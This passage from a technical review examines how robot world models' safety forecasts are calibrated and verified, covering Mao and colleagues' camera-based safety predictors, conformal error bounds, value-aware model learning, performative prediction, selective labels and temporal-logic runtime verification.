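A robot's world model, unlike an image classifier, has to forecast what happens while a controller acts, sometimes more than a hundred frames ahead. Mao and colleagues provide the closest published test in this setting of calibrating only the specification event, because they recalibrate only the forecast probability of safety.

### Safety predictions from camera images

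The experiments use three systems, each with a controller that sees only camera images:

- a simulated racing car, which is safe while it is on the track
- a simulated cart that balances a pole, which is safe while the pole leans by no more than 6 degrees
- a Donkey Car, a small physical robot car, which is safe while it is in the right-hand lane.

Mao and colleagues tested four direct predictors, which estimate the probability of safety straight from recent images, and four forecast-first predictors, which forecast a later frame in compressed form and pass it to an evaluator. The paper calls these designs monolithic and composite. To recalibrate a predictor, they tried seven standard methods on held-out data and kept the one with the lowest calibration error.

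The table compares a direct predictor, built on a standard image-recognition network, with a forecast-first predictor that uses a transformer. It shows calibration errors before and after recalibration. A false positive is a dangerous case that the predictor labels safe.

| System | Frames ahead | False positives, direct | False positives, forecast-first | Calibration error, direct | Calibration error, forecast-first |
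|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 27% | 18% | 0.072 → 0.008 | 0.014 → 0.001 |
| | 120 | 39% | 27% | 0.135 → 0.009 | 0.003 → 0.003 |
| | 180 | 54% | 36% | 0.139 → 0.009 | 0.052 → below 0.001 |
| Cart pole | 10 | 8% | 4% | 0.135 → 0.003 | 0.010 → 0.003 |
| | 20 | 28% | 25% | 0.403 → 0.003 | 0.143 → 0.008 |
| | 30 | 34% | 28% | 0.739 → 0.006 | 0.259 → 0.011 |
| Donkey Car | 30 | 26% | 32% | 0.066 → 0.029 | 0.066 → 0.004 |
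| | 60 | 37% | 35% | 0.181 → 0.061 | 0.123 → 0.074 |
| | 90 | 43% | 42% | 0.280 → 0.075 | 0.221 → 0.146 |

Across all eight predictors, recalibration lowered the calibration error in 71 of 72 cases. It worked well in the simulations and less well on the physical car. Scarce data may be part of the reason, since the racing car had 60,000 examples for calibration alone, while the Donkey Car had little more than 10,000 labelled images in total. Labelling those images took only 5 to 10 hours of human work.

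The false positives again show that a well-calibrated predictor can still be inaccurate. At 180 frames, the direct predictor for the racing car has a calibration error of only 0.009 after recalibration, but it labels more than half of the dangerous cases safe. Each case gets the label with the higher predicted probability, which amounts to a 50% risk limit. A verifier with a 5% limit would accept far fewer dangerous cases, but also many fewer safe ones.

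Such a verifier also needs a small calibration error among the plans it accepts. The acceptance bound implies that an overall calibration error of 0.009 could add up to 9 percentage points to the risk if the verifier accepts a tenth of all plans. For the Donkey Car at 90 frames, an error of 0.146 could add up to 29 points even if the verifier accepts half of them. The experiments do not measure the calibration error among accepted plans.

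Some of the reported values are inconsistent with each other. The calibration error cannot exceed the square root of the average squared error, which the paper also reports. Eight of the 144 pairs of values break this rule, including all three uncalibrated results for the direct cart-pole predictor in the table. At 30 frames, for example, its calibration error is listed as 0.739, but its average squared error is 0.190, so the calibration error can be at most about 0.44. The large drop after recalibration appears on all three systems, so it is more credible than any single entry.

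### Whether forecasting first helps

A predictor that learns how the car moves might be expected to see further ahead than one that only learns to label images. The two versions of this research disagree about that. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, direct predictors did better at long horizons. For the racing car at 180 frames, the best of them reached an F1 score of 75%, against at most 64% for the forecast-first predictors of the same type. (The F1 score is high only if a predictor finds most of the safe cases and rarely labels a dangerous case safe.)

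Mao and colleagues later reached the opposite conclusion, but their results support it mainly for the racing car and for one design. The forecast-first transformer in the table scored 79% at 180 frames, compared with 75% for the best direct predictor and 62% for an older forecast-first design. On the Donkey Car, the two predictors in the table had identical F1 scores at 60 and 90 frames. The quality of the forecaster therefore seems to matter more than whether a design forecasts first.

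Forecasting first also causes errors because the forecast images are distorted. One evaluator mislabelled only 0.4% of dangerous racing-car images as safe, but 53% when the distortion was strong. Mao and colleagues reduced this to 7% without any new labels. They make several altered copies of each forecast image, for example with different colours or a slight rotation, and adjust the evaluator until it gives a confident and consistent answer across the copies. For the cart pole, the rate fell only from 22% to 17%. The method also rewards confidence, which could make the probabilities less well calibrated, and the paper tests the adapted evaluators only for accuracy.

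Both versions train on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and the earlier one also balances its test data. Probabilities calibrated on balanced data do not apply to ordinary driving, where unsafe cases are less common. If half the calibration cases are unsafe but only 5% of real ones are, a forecast risk of 20% corresponds to a real risk of about 1.3%. A verifier with a 5% limit would reject plans that it should accept. The later paper mentions balancing only the training data, so recalibration could still correct the probabilities.

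### The guarantee on the calibration error

Mao and colleagues add an error bound to each forecast, using conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. With the settings of the earlier version for the racing car, it works as follows:

1. Sort 60,000 validation examples by forecast and divide them into 10 bins of 6,000.
2. Draw 1,000 examples at random from a bin, allowing repeats, and record the gap between their average forecast and the fraction that were really safe.
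3. Repeat this 200 times and use the 191st smallest gap as the bin's error bound.

If someone draws another 1,000 examples from the same bin, the gap will be within the bound with at least 95% probability. On the test data, the bounds held in 96% of cases for the racing car and the cart pole, and in 99% for the Donkey Car.

The theorem applies only to averages within a bin, although the paper's goal is to bound the error of individual forecasts. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in these averages, as in the earlier example of day and night driving.

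The bound is also relative to one fixed set of validation examples, whose frequencies may differ from the real ones. This hardly matters for the racing car, because with 6,000 examples per bin, a frequency near 50% is typically off by 0.6 percentage points, less than the 1.6 points of chance variation that the draws of 1,000 already include. If the Donkey Car's images were divided equally among four datasets and ten bins, each bin would hold about 250 examples, and the typical error would be 3 points.

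Another assumption is that every example comes from an independent trajectory. Neighbouring frames from one drive would violate this because they look almost the same. The racing car's 420,000 examples would require as many separate drives, which a simulator could provide. 10,000 images of a physical car seem unlikely to have come from 10,000 drives.

The later paper's formal definition compares the average forecast with the fraction of cases where the "prediction is safe", which would mean checking the predictor against its own labels. This wording is probably a slip, because the algorithm and the theorem use the real safety outcome, and the earlier version describes the quantity as the fraction of predictions that are indeed safe.

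A more serious mismatch is that, according to the introduction, the method predicts the probability that the car will stay on the track for the next k frames, but the formal label records only whether the car is safe at frame k. A car that leaves the track at frame 60 and is back on it by frame 180 counts as safe at 180. If the car is off the track in 3% of plans at each of frames 60, 120 and 180, the share of plans in which it is off at one or more of these frames could be anything from 3% to 9%. The same method would work with a label for the whole interval, but the published numbers do not measure whether the car stays on the track throughout.

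The bounds are also wide compared with a strict risk limit. They average 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for the cart pole and 0.063 for the Donkey Car. A cautious verifier would add the bound to the forecast risk, so with a 5% limit and a bound of 0.092 it would reject every plan. The racing-car average is the same in both versions, and the earlier version breaks it down into averages of about 0.016 for direct predictors and 0.245 for forecast-first ones. With a bound of 0.016, the verifier could accept plans with a forecast risk of up to 3.4%.

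*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) takes the opposite approach and bounds the error in the whole forecast of the next compressed state. It uses half of its calibration data to estimate how large the errors usually are in each direction, and the other half to scale the bound so that it holds at a chosen rate. The allowed failure rate was 10% on two tasks and 40% on a task with a rope. The calibration data came from the same expert demonstrations that trained the model, so the measured errors are probably smaller than they would be on new demonstrations.

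Mao and colleagues show that calibrating the event alone is feasible, but not how much it saves, because they do not calibrate the whole forecast for comparison.

### Recalibrating a model for planning

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a recalibration step to the usual cycle in which an agent collects experience, trains a world model and plans with it. After each round of training, a small second model corrects the world model's forecast probabilities using held-out data. For example, a car's position should fall below the forecast 90th percentile 90% of the time. If it does so only 80% of the time, the second model relabels that percentile as the 80th.

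Malik and colleagues prove that a policy's value (its expected total reward), averaged over all the states the policy visits, is the same under a calibrated model as in reality. Because of this averaging, even a model that always forecasts the overall frequencies satisfies the theorem. The evidence that calibration improves planning therefore comes from the experiments.

One of these experiments used sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Each day, an agent ordered perishable goods based on forecast demand, and its loss was the number of units wasted plus the number that customers wanted but could not buy.

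| Method | Units wasted | Unmet demand | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated model | 3,148 | 17,358 | 20,506 |
| Calibrated model | 7,466 | 9,327 | 16,793 |
| Fixed rule: stock 1.5 times expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | 25,516 |

Calibration reduced the total loss by 18%, although the paper's text gives 14%. The agent wasted more than twice as much food but ran out far less often. This was a better balance because waste and shortages counted equally.

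On HalfCheetah, a standard task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, the calibrated agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. On the two other control tasks, it did at least as well as the uncalibrated agent.

The third set of tests used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options and learns only the reward of its choice. On census data, calibration raised the total reward from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. As expected, it made no difference on two artificial datasets that fitted the model's assumptions, because those forecasts were already calibrated.

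Malik and colleagues point out that an uncalibrated model can still lead to good decisions if it ranks the actions correctly. A planner that only has to find the best action can therefore tolerate errors that would mislead a verifier with a fixed limit. Malik and colleagues also corrected each forecast quantity separately, and they say that recalibrating a joint forecast of many dependent quantities is computationally intractable without approximations. This is another reason to recalibrate only the specification event, whose forecast is a single number.

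### Value-aware model learning

Recalibration corrects a model after training, whereas value-aware model learning trains the model to be accurate about what matters for the decision. The value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. A value-aware model may predict the wrong next state, as long as the average value of the states it predicts is right.

The same idea applies to risk if V(s) stands for the chance of leaving the track at some later time, starting from state s. The training loss is then

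( average V over the model's next states − average V over the real next states )².

If this is zero at every step, the errors in Zhu and colleagues' identity are also zero, and the predicted risk for the whole trajectory is correct.

In practice, training cannot use the exact averages. The usual method draws one next state from the model, takes the one that really occurred, and squares the difference between their values. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that this can favour the wrong model. On average, the sampled loss equals

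the loss above + the variance of V under the model + the variance of V in reality.

No model can change the last term, but a model can reduce the middle term by predicting less variety than actually occurs. A car's model can then leave out rare dangers.

Suppose the next stretch of road is icy with a probability of 20%. On ice, the car has a 40% chance of leaving the track later, and on a dry road it has none, so the true risk is 8%. The model only has to learn the chance of ice:

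| Forecast chance of ice | Forecast risk | Loss with one model sample | Loss with four model samples | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 8% | 0.0512 | 0.0320 | 0.0256 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.0416 | 0.0308 | 0.0272 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.0320 | 0.0320 | 0.0320 |

With one sample, the loss is lowest for a model that never forecasts ice. Averaging four samples divides the variance penalty by four, and the loss is then lowest at a 10% chance of ice. A plan with a true risk of 8% then has a forecast risk of 4%, so a verifier with a 5% limit would accept it. More driving data would not help, because the loss would still be lowest at the wrong probability.

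Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting an estimate of the variance penalty. The estimate requires at least two samples from the model, which are easy to get because they need no new real-world experience. In the example, the corrected loss is lowest at the true value of 20%.

Many systems avoid the problem by using a deterministic model, which forecasts a single next state and so has no variance. Voelcker and colleagues prove that this can be enough for one step, provided that values change continuously between connected states. For instance, if a slightly damp road had a later risk of exactly 8%, a model could get the risk right by always forecasting a slightly damp road, even though that forecast would be wrong about the road every time.

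The value function can also be wrong. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, inspired a loss that trains the model and the value function together. If the model samples an icy road when the real road was dry, this loss pulls the value of ice towards the value of a dry road. Over many samples, the two values move closer together, so the risk on ice looks too low. The variance correction does not fully fix this, because it corrects only the average value, not the value of each state. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and a separate, standard method for the value function.

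On thousands of small random problems with 50 states each, the correction reliably gave the most accurate value predictions, except where the outcomes were almost deterministic and had little variance to correct. In a second experiment, agents learned to control a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog on seven tasks. The correction clearly improved the humanoid's rewards when one loss trained both the model and the value function. The gain was smaller when the loss trained only the model, and the dog's results changed little. The corrected models predicted more varied outcomes, but this did not noticeably reduce the error in their value predictions. The effect is well established in theory and in small problems but less consistent in large ones. None of these tests measured the calibration of a risk forecast.

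A loss is "calibrated" if every model that minimises it also minimises the loss that the designer cares about. The paper's title can mislead here, because the term does not mean that the trained model's probabilities match frequencies. A model trained with a calibrated loss on too little data can still forecast a 4% risk where the true risk is 8%, so a verifier would have to test its forecasts like any others.

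### Tests on physical robots

Recalibration cannot supply information that the sensors miss. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, show this with a robot arm in two kitchen-like tasks. In one, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72°C. A safety filter takes over from the normal controller when its world model predicts danger. In 20 trials, a filter trained with both an ordinary and an infrared camera always lifted the pan in time, while a filter with only the ordinary camera failed in 85% of trials.

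A simple accuracy score greatly understates the difference between using ordinary and infrared images. A classifier that saw only ordinary images labelled 87% of them correctly as safe or unsafe, compared with 97% for infrared. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, the scores were 63% and 98%.

In the other task, the arm must tilt an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice, without spilling. Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials with a full bottle. The model with only a camera had predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the arm's finger did so only once.

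This result measures missed spills, which can happen even when forecasts are well calibrated. Half of the training bottles were empty and the camera could not see inside them, so a calibrated forecast from images would still be too low for full bottles and too high for empty ones. Kim and colleagues improved safety on the two tasks by using the extra sensors during training and by calibrating how cautious the controller should be, though both changes made the robot more conservative.

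*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts a safety filter during operation, using estimates of the world model's current errors. The adjusted filter was safer than existing filters in simulation and hardware tests. It reacts to errors and offers no formal guarantee of safety. The paper's theorem assumes that the calibration runs resemble those in operation, but the filter's own interventions can make them differ.

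These hardware tests are all research experiments, not records from robots in regular service. A company's involvement does not by itself mean that a system has been tested in service. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), who work for a Chinese robotics firm, measured how fast their system runs on the computers intended for the firm's robots, but they tested its safety only in simulation. Their world model scores up to 16 candidate actions for progress and risk, and a separate program uses fixed rules about geometry and motion to remove any action that breaks a constraint.

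Adding a calibration term to the training cut the calibration error by more than two thirds without making the forecasts less accurate. Over 600 simulated episodes, the full system completed 7 percentage points more tasks than the fixed rules alone, and the share of collisions that it failed to predict fell from 21% to 14%. Its 3-point lead over a version that only ranked the actions could be due to chance.

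Zhong and colleagues use fixed rules to decide which actions are safe enough to permit, and let the calibrated forecast influence only which permitted action the robot takes. This protects the robot from errors in the learned model, but only for hazards that the rules describe. Preventing a spill from an opaque bottle, for example, would require a separate rule and a sensor that could tell whether the bottle was full.

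## When actions change the outcomes or the specification changes

The proofs for decision calibration and omniprediction compare different decision rules on the same outcomes. A hospital can work out what it would have lost by treating every lesion, because a lesion's diagnosis is the same whatever the hospital does. A controller, however, acts to change the outcomes. If the car brakes, it usually stays on the track, and the recording doesn't show whether the original plan would have failed.

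Engineers therefore can't measure the loss used so far, which assigns a loss of 1 to rejecting a plan that would have stayed on the track. They could measure it on the padded test track only because every plan ran. In ordinary driving they need a different loss, such as 20 for each departure and 1 for each stop. If braking always works, running a plan with risk r has an expected loss of 20r and braking has a loss of 1, so the risk limit is still 5%.

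### An accurate warning that looks wrong

The fully calibrated model from the 1,000 test-track plans forecasts a risk of 2% for 500 plans, 10% for 300 and 40% for 200. Suppose the engineers now switch on the verifier with a 5% limit, and braking instead of following a rejected plan always keeps the car on the track. The 500 accepted plans lead to 10 departures, as forecast. The model forecasts 110 departures for the 500 rejected plans, but none occur. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes therefore gives an error of 22 percentage points for the rejected plans, although each forecast was right about the risk of carrying out the plan.

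An engineer who tried to correct this error would lower those 500 forecasts to 0%. The verifier would then accept every plan, the car would leave the track 120 times, and the next correction would raise the forecasts again. If a plan has a 40% risk when it runs, no forecast for it is accurate. With a forecast below 5%, the plan runs and the risk is 40%, while with a higher forecast, the car brakes and the risk is zero.

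*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) describes the same problem in American schools, which use forecasts to find pupils who are unlikely to graduate. If a school helps those pupils and they graduate, the forecasts look wrong. Researchers call a forecast performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

The remedy is to give a separate forecast for each action, such as a 40% risk if the plan runs and 0% if the car brakes. Both numbers stay true whatever the verifier does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that unless the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action, engineers who know only which variables influence which can't be sure that correct forecasts of this kind exist. That condition would fail if, for example, the controller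 drove an accepted plan more gently whenever the forecast risk was high, unless the forecasts treated gentle driving as a separate action.

The acceptance condition is already a test of this kind. It counts errors only for accepted plans, and those plans ran, so braking when a plan is rejected doesn't distort it.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster who may randomise can make even single-number forecasts match outcomes, however strongly the forecasts influence those outcomes. But the general method covers tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and a verifier's limit is a sharp jump. For the 40% plans, a model could forecast just under 5% one time in eight and just over 5% otherwise. The car would then leave the track 5% of the time, matching the average forecast, but every accepted plan would have a 40% risk.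 The error on a threshold test at 5% is about 0.044, and no other way of mixing the forecasts does better on both the accepted and the rejected plans.

Matching the outcomes can also be harmful. Suppose the car's original plan has a 2% risk of leaving the track, but any forecast above 5% makes the car swerve, which takes it off the track 30% of the time. Forecasts of 2% and 30% are then both correct, but the second causes the car to leave the track 15 times as often. Perdomo proves that a predictor can pass every bounded calibration test and still have the largest squared error of any predictor in a comparison class, when each is judged on the outcomes it causes. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) similarly reports that AI systems that only make predictions can usually find a forecast that comes true, but that its score can be arbitrarily bad.

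### Performative omniprediction

Kim and Perdomo extend omniprediction to forecasts for each action. Let r(x, a) be the forecast chance of the event if the car takes action a in situation x. The best response to a loss ℓ is the action with the lowest expected loss, where each action has its own forecast. The model r is a performative omnipredictor for losses L and comparison rules C, with error ε, if

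E[ loss ℓ when the car follows best_ℓ ] ≤ E[ loss ℓ when the car follows c ] + ε

for every ℓ in L and every c in C. The change from ordinary omniprediction is that each rule is judged on the outcomes it causes.

The best response now depends on how much an action reduces the risk. On a wet bend, the plan might have a 10% risk of leaving the track, and braking an 8% risk because the car skids. If leaving the track has a loss of 20 and stopping has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 2.0 for running the plan and 2.6 for braking. A verifier that uses only the plan's risk would brake, despite the higher expected loss.

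The proof with simulated outcomes from ordinary omniprediction also works here, and again gives an error of 2e if true and simulated losses differ by at most e. The result holds for any bounded losses, even ones with opposite aims, and doesn't require small changes in the action to have small effects.

Kim and Perdomo do require data in which somebody chose the actions at random. With k equally likely actions, the average loss of a rule c is

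k · E[ loss · 1[random action = c(X)] ].

The estimate uses only the trials in which the random action happened to match the rule's choice, and multiplies their losses by k to make up for the trials left out. One dataset can therefore evaluate many rules without deploying each one. For two actions, losses between 0 and 1, and a thousand pairs of losses and rules, the paper's bound requires about 850,000 trials to estimate every average loss to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. For a million pairs, it requires 1.4 million. Training the omnipredictor takes far more trials, on the order of k³/ε⁴ in the simplest version. For two actions and ε = 0.01, that is 800 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

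Full calibration is even harder here because each forecast lists one probability per action. If probabilities are rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 121 possible lists for two actions and about 26 billion for ten. Kim and Perdomo adapt decision calibration so that its definition avoids this growth, but finding the worst loss may still take computing time exponential in the number of actions.

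Their setting is also limited in that an action may change the outcome but not which situations arise. This matters for driving because a car that brakes before one bend reaches the next one more slowly. Engineers can treat a whole drive as one case and the choice of controller as the action, but each drive then supplies only one data point.

### The missing outcomes of rejected plans

In normal operation, engineers see outcomes only for the plans the verifier accepts. If the model underestimates a plan's risk and the verifier accepts the plan, the departures show up in the data, but if the model overestimates the risk and the verifier rejects the plan, nobody learns that it was harmless. Engineers can therefore use ordinary driving data to check whether accepted plans are safe enough, but not to count the harmless plans the verifier rejects.

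Retraining can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example, which amounts to a lender with two types of applicant, all of whom would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, and raising it increases the repayment forecast for the rarer type and lowers it for the more common type. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, training would set the number to zero and treat both types alike. But if the number starts above zero, the lender accepts only the rarer type and sees them all repay, and retraining raises the number to the highest value allowed. The forecast for the more common type, who make up 90% of applicants, falls even though no applicant's behaviour has changed.

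*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) names two assumptions under which the missing outcomes can be recovered statistically:

- Among cases with the same recorded information, whether the outcome is visible doesn't depend on what the outcome is.
- Every kind of case has some chance of being visible.

A verifier with a fixed limit meets the first assumption if the engineers record its forecasts, but it fails the second because plans with forecasts above the limit never run. Reweighting the data can't fix this. The engineers have to run some of the rejected plans, using a padded track or a good simulator if the plans are dangerous.

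The actions don't have to be equally likely, as long as their probabilities are known and none is zero. Suppose the verifier lets through 1% of the plans it would otherwise reject. Out of 100,000 plans, it would normally reject 50,000, so 500 of those now run and about 110 leave the track. The estimated average risk of rejected plans is therefore 22%, give or take 4 percentage points. The extra departures add 11% to the 1,000 expected from accepted plans, which may be acceptable for a small car on a padded track but not for a car on a public road.

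A human safety driver can break the first assumption. Suppose 50 of the 500 plans forecast at 2% run on ice that the camera can't see, and all ten expected departures are among them. The driver notices the ice and takes over in 40 of those 50. The recordings then show about 2 departures in 460 runs, or 0.4%, so the model seems to overestimate the risk almost fivefold. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) found the same distortion in simulated medical data, where a perfectly calibrated model looked miscalibrated on the patients whose outcomes were visible. Weighting the visible cases recovered the true curve. The same correction for the car would count each uninterrupted icy run five times, which requires records of the ice and of how often the driver takes over on it.

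Without these assumptions, engineers can still calculate a range. If 10 of the 500 accepted plans leave the track and nothing is known about the 500 rejected ones, then between 10 and 510 plans would have left the track if all 1,000 had run. If the rejected plans' average risk is known to be between 10% and 40%, the range narrows to between 60 and 210. Valdrighi and colleagues retrain models on the worst case within such ranges. They prove that when the ranges are narrow or rejections are rare, each retrained model stays close to the one that complete data would give. In their lending simulation, the results closely matched those with complete data.

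### A changed controller or verifier

Calibration data depend on the controller used to collect them. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the circular problem this creates for vehicles that share space with people. A new controller changes how others behave, which changes the data, and recalibrating on the new data changes the controller again.

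Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, deal with this by making changes in small steps:

1. Start with a threshold so strict that the loss is zero. For the car, this means accepting nothing.
2. Collect fresh data under the current threshold.
3. Loosen the threshold only as far as measured loss + sampling margin + τ · (size of the change) stays within the target.
4. Repeat until the steps become very small.

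The factor τ accounts for how strongly changing the threshold alters the data. If τ is large enough, every threshold used along the way meets the target with the chosen confidence. Engineers have to estimate τ from their knowledge of the problem, since they can't measure a threshold's effect before using it.

Li and colleagues tested this on simulated credit applicants who adjusted their applications to get approval. With 2,000 applicants per round, the share who received automatic approval and then defaulted stayed below the 30% target, even for some values of τ smaller than the theory requires. A safety target is much stricter. With a sampling margin of 0.002, up to 100 rounds and 95% confidence overall, Hoeffding's inequality requires about a million cases per round, though sharper inequalities require fewer. The third step also uses the outcomes of plans that the old threshold rejected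 but the new one would accept. For a car, those outcomes are missing, so the engineers would have to run some of the plans first.

Other methods give weaker guarantees, according to the comparison in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Reweighting old data to resemble data from the new controller gives a guarantee that holds only on average over possible calibration datasets. Repeated recalibration can converge to a stable controller, but gives no guarantee after each update. Methods that adjust during operation control only the long-run error rate, so a car could have most of its failures in the first week after an update.

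### A conformal method for temporal-logic specifications

If engineers can limit how much conditions have changed, they can build the change into the verifier's safety margin. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, do this for specifications in signal temporal logic. Each trajectory gets a score, which is positive if it satisfies the specification. The method has four steps:

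1. While the system runs, predict the rest of the trajectory and compute its score.
2. On K calibration trajectories, usually from a simulator, record how much the predicted score exceeded the real one.
3. Sort these errors and choose a high-ranking one as the safety margin.
4. Report that the specification will hold if the predicted score is larger than the margin.

If conditions have not changed and the allowed failure probability is δ, the rank in the third step is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If the distribution may have shifted by up to ε in total variation (the largest change in any event's probability), the rank rises to (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε).

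The running example is a simulated F-16 aircraft that must stay at a height of at least 60 feet. The example uses 2,000 calibration trajectories and δ = 0.2, and the noise in the height has a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in operation. Without the shift, the margin would be the 1,601st smallest error. The change in noise shifts the distribution of a single height reading by about 0.074. If the error depended on only one reading, a bound of ε = 0.08 would therefore be enough, and the margin would be the 1,761st smallest error.

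Over 100 independent readings, the same change in noise adds up to a shift of more than 0.7. The method would give no finite margin for a shift that large, because ε must be smaller than δ. But the theorem only needs a bound on the shift in the prediction errors, which is never larger than the shift in the whole trajectory. As with calibration, the requirement can be much easier to meet for what the specification checks than for everything the model forecasts.

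The method assumes that the calibration trajectories are independent, that the specification covers a limited time and that ε is known. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on drone swarms, says that the exact value of ε is often unknown in practice and that engineers can treat it as a setting for how cautious to be. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a limited set of trajectories from real operation to estimate how the distribution has changed, and reweights the calibration data to match.

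The guarantee also applies to all trajectories taken together, not to the accepted ones separately. If a verifier accepts a plan whenever the predicted score exceeds the margin, at most a share δ of all plans are accepted and then fail. With δ = 0.2 and half the plans accepted, up to 40% of the accepted plans could fail. To limit that figure to 5%, δ would have to be 0.025, and ε even smaller.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses a margin of this kind to trigger a safety override. As with braking, the override changes the rest of the trajectory, so engineers can't use those runs to check the warnings.

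### When many specifications require a full model

A model calibrated for one event may be useless for the next specification, so a long enough list of specifications might require a full model. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) provides a way to study this. It calls two models value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a given set of policies and a given set of functions of the state. A Bellman update computes a state's value from the immediate reward and the average value of the next states. A value-equivalent model can omit anything that doesn't affect these averages, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes.

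For a verifier, the policy is the controller and the function is the chance of a later violation from each state. Each function fixes one weighted average of the next-state probabilities. Since the probabilities of n outcomes add up to 1, n − 1 unrelated functions determine them all. The car example has three outcomes, so a model that gets the risks for two specifications right in every situation has the full distribution right. One specification limits leaving the track on either side, and the other limits leaving it on the outside, where there is a wall.

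With camera images, there are so many possible outcomes that even hundreds of rules leave most of the model unconstrained. Rules also overlap, since the risk of leaving the track within six seconds adds little to the risk of leaving it within five. But the function changes with the time remaining, so at ten steps a second, a five-second specification already involves about 50 functions, and every new controller has its own set.

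Value equivalence requires correct averages in every state, which is more than a verifier needs. The acceptance condition requires only that the errors average out over the accepted plans. A verifier that tests each of two specifications only in this way therefore doesn't need a full model.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent capable of achieving a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a world model, which others can recover from its behaviour. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Neither result applies directly to a verifier, which pursues no goals and may check only a single specification.

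A verifier that could handle any specification would contain a full model, though, and the proof is much simpler. We can have it check the specification "the next state is not s′" for one action, first with a limit of 50%, then 25% or 75%, and so on. Ten verdicts determine the probability of s′ to within 0.001. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model. So whether a verifier must contain a full model depends on whether the specifications come from a short list or could be anything. *General agents contain world models* suggests looking for sets of simple "universal" tasks that imply a world model. If such sets exist for specifications too, and some are small, even a short list could require a full model, as the two rules for the three-outcome car do.

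### Recalibrating for a new specification

Engineers can recalibrate when a new specification arrives instead of preparing for every one in advance, and they can often reuse old recordings. If the rule changes from "stay on the track" to "stay on the track and below 50 km/h", a program can relabel every recorded drive, as long as the recordings include speed.

Whether that is enough depends on how the specification changes. Adding a condition can only raise the risk of a violation. If the forecasts respect this and the limit stays the same, the new verifier accepts only plans that the old one would have accepted, so their outcomes are already on record. Relaxing or replacing a rule makes the verifier accept plans it used to reject. The outcomes of those plans are missing, so somebody has to run them.

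Engineers can test many specifications on the same old data. With a 5% limit and a tolerance of 0.01, one acceptance test needs about 16,500 cases, and a hundred tests on the same cases need about 42,000. But engineers need new cases if they chose the specifications or adjusted the model after looking at the old ones.

Even collecting 16,500 new cases each time the specification changes would take less data than calibrating everything, unless it changes very often. Auditing every rounded forecast over ten outcomes takes 9 million cases, enough for about 560 separate recalibrations, although the two figures don't have the same precision.

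A new specification also changes when the car brakes, and therefore which situations it meets. After relabelling the data, engineers should therefore run a check under the new verifier. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate among accepted plans is below 1%, they need 299 accepted plans without a violation, or about 25 minutes of driving at five seconds per plan. For a limit of one in a million, they need 173 days of driving. At that level, recalibrating after every change is practical only if the specification rarely changes, or if a simulator whose accuracy the engineers have checked separately can supply most of the data.
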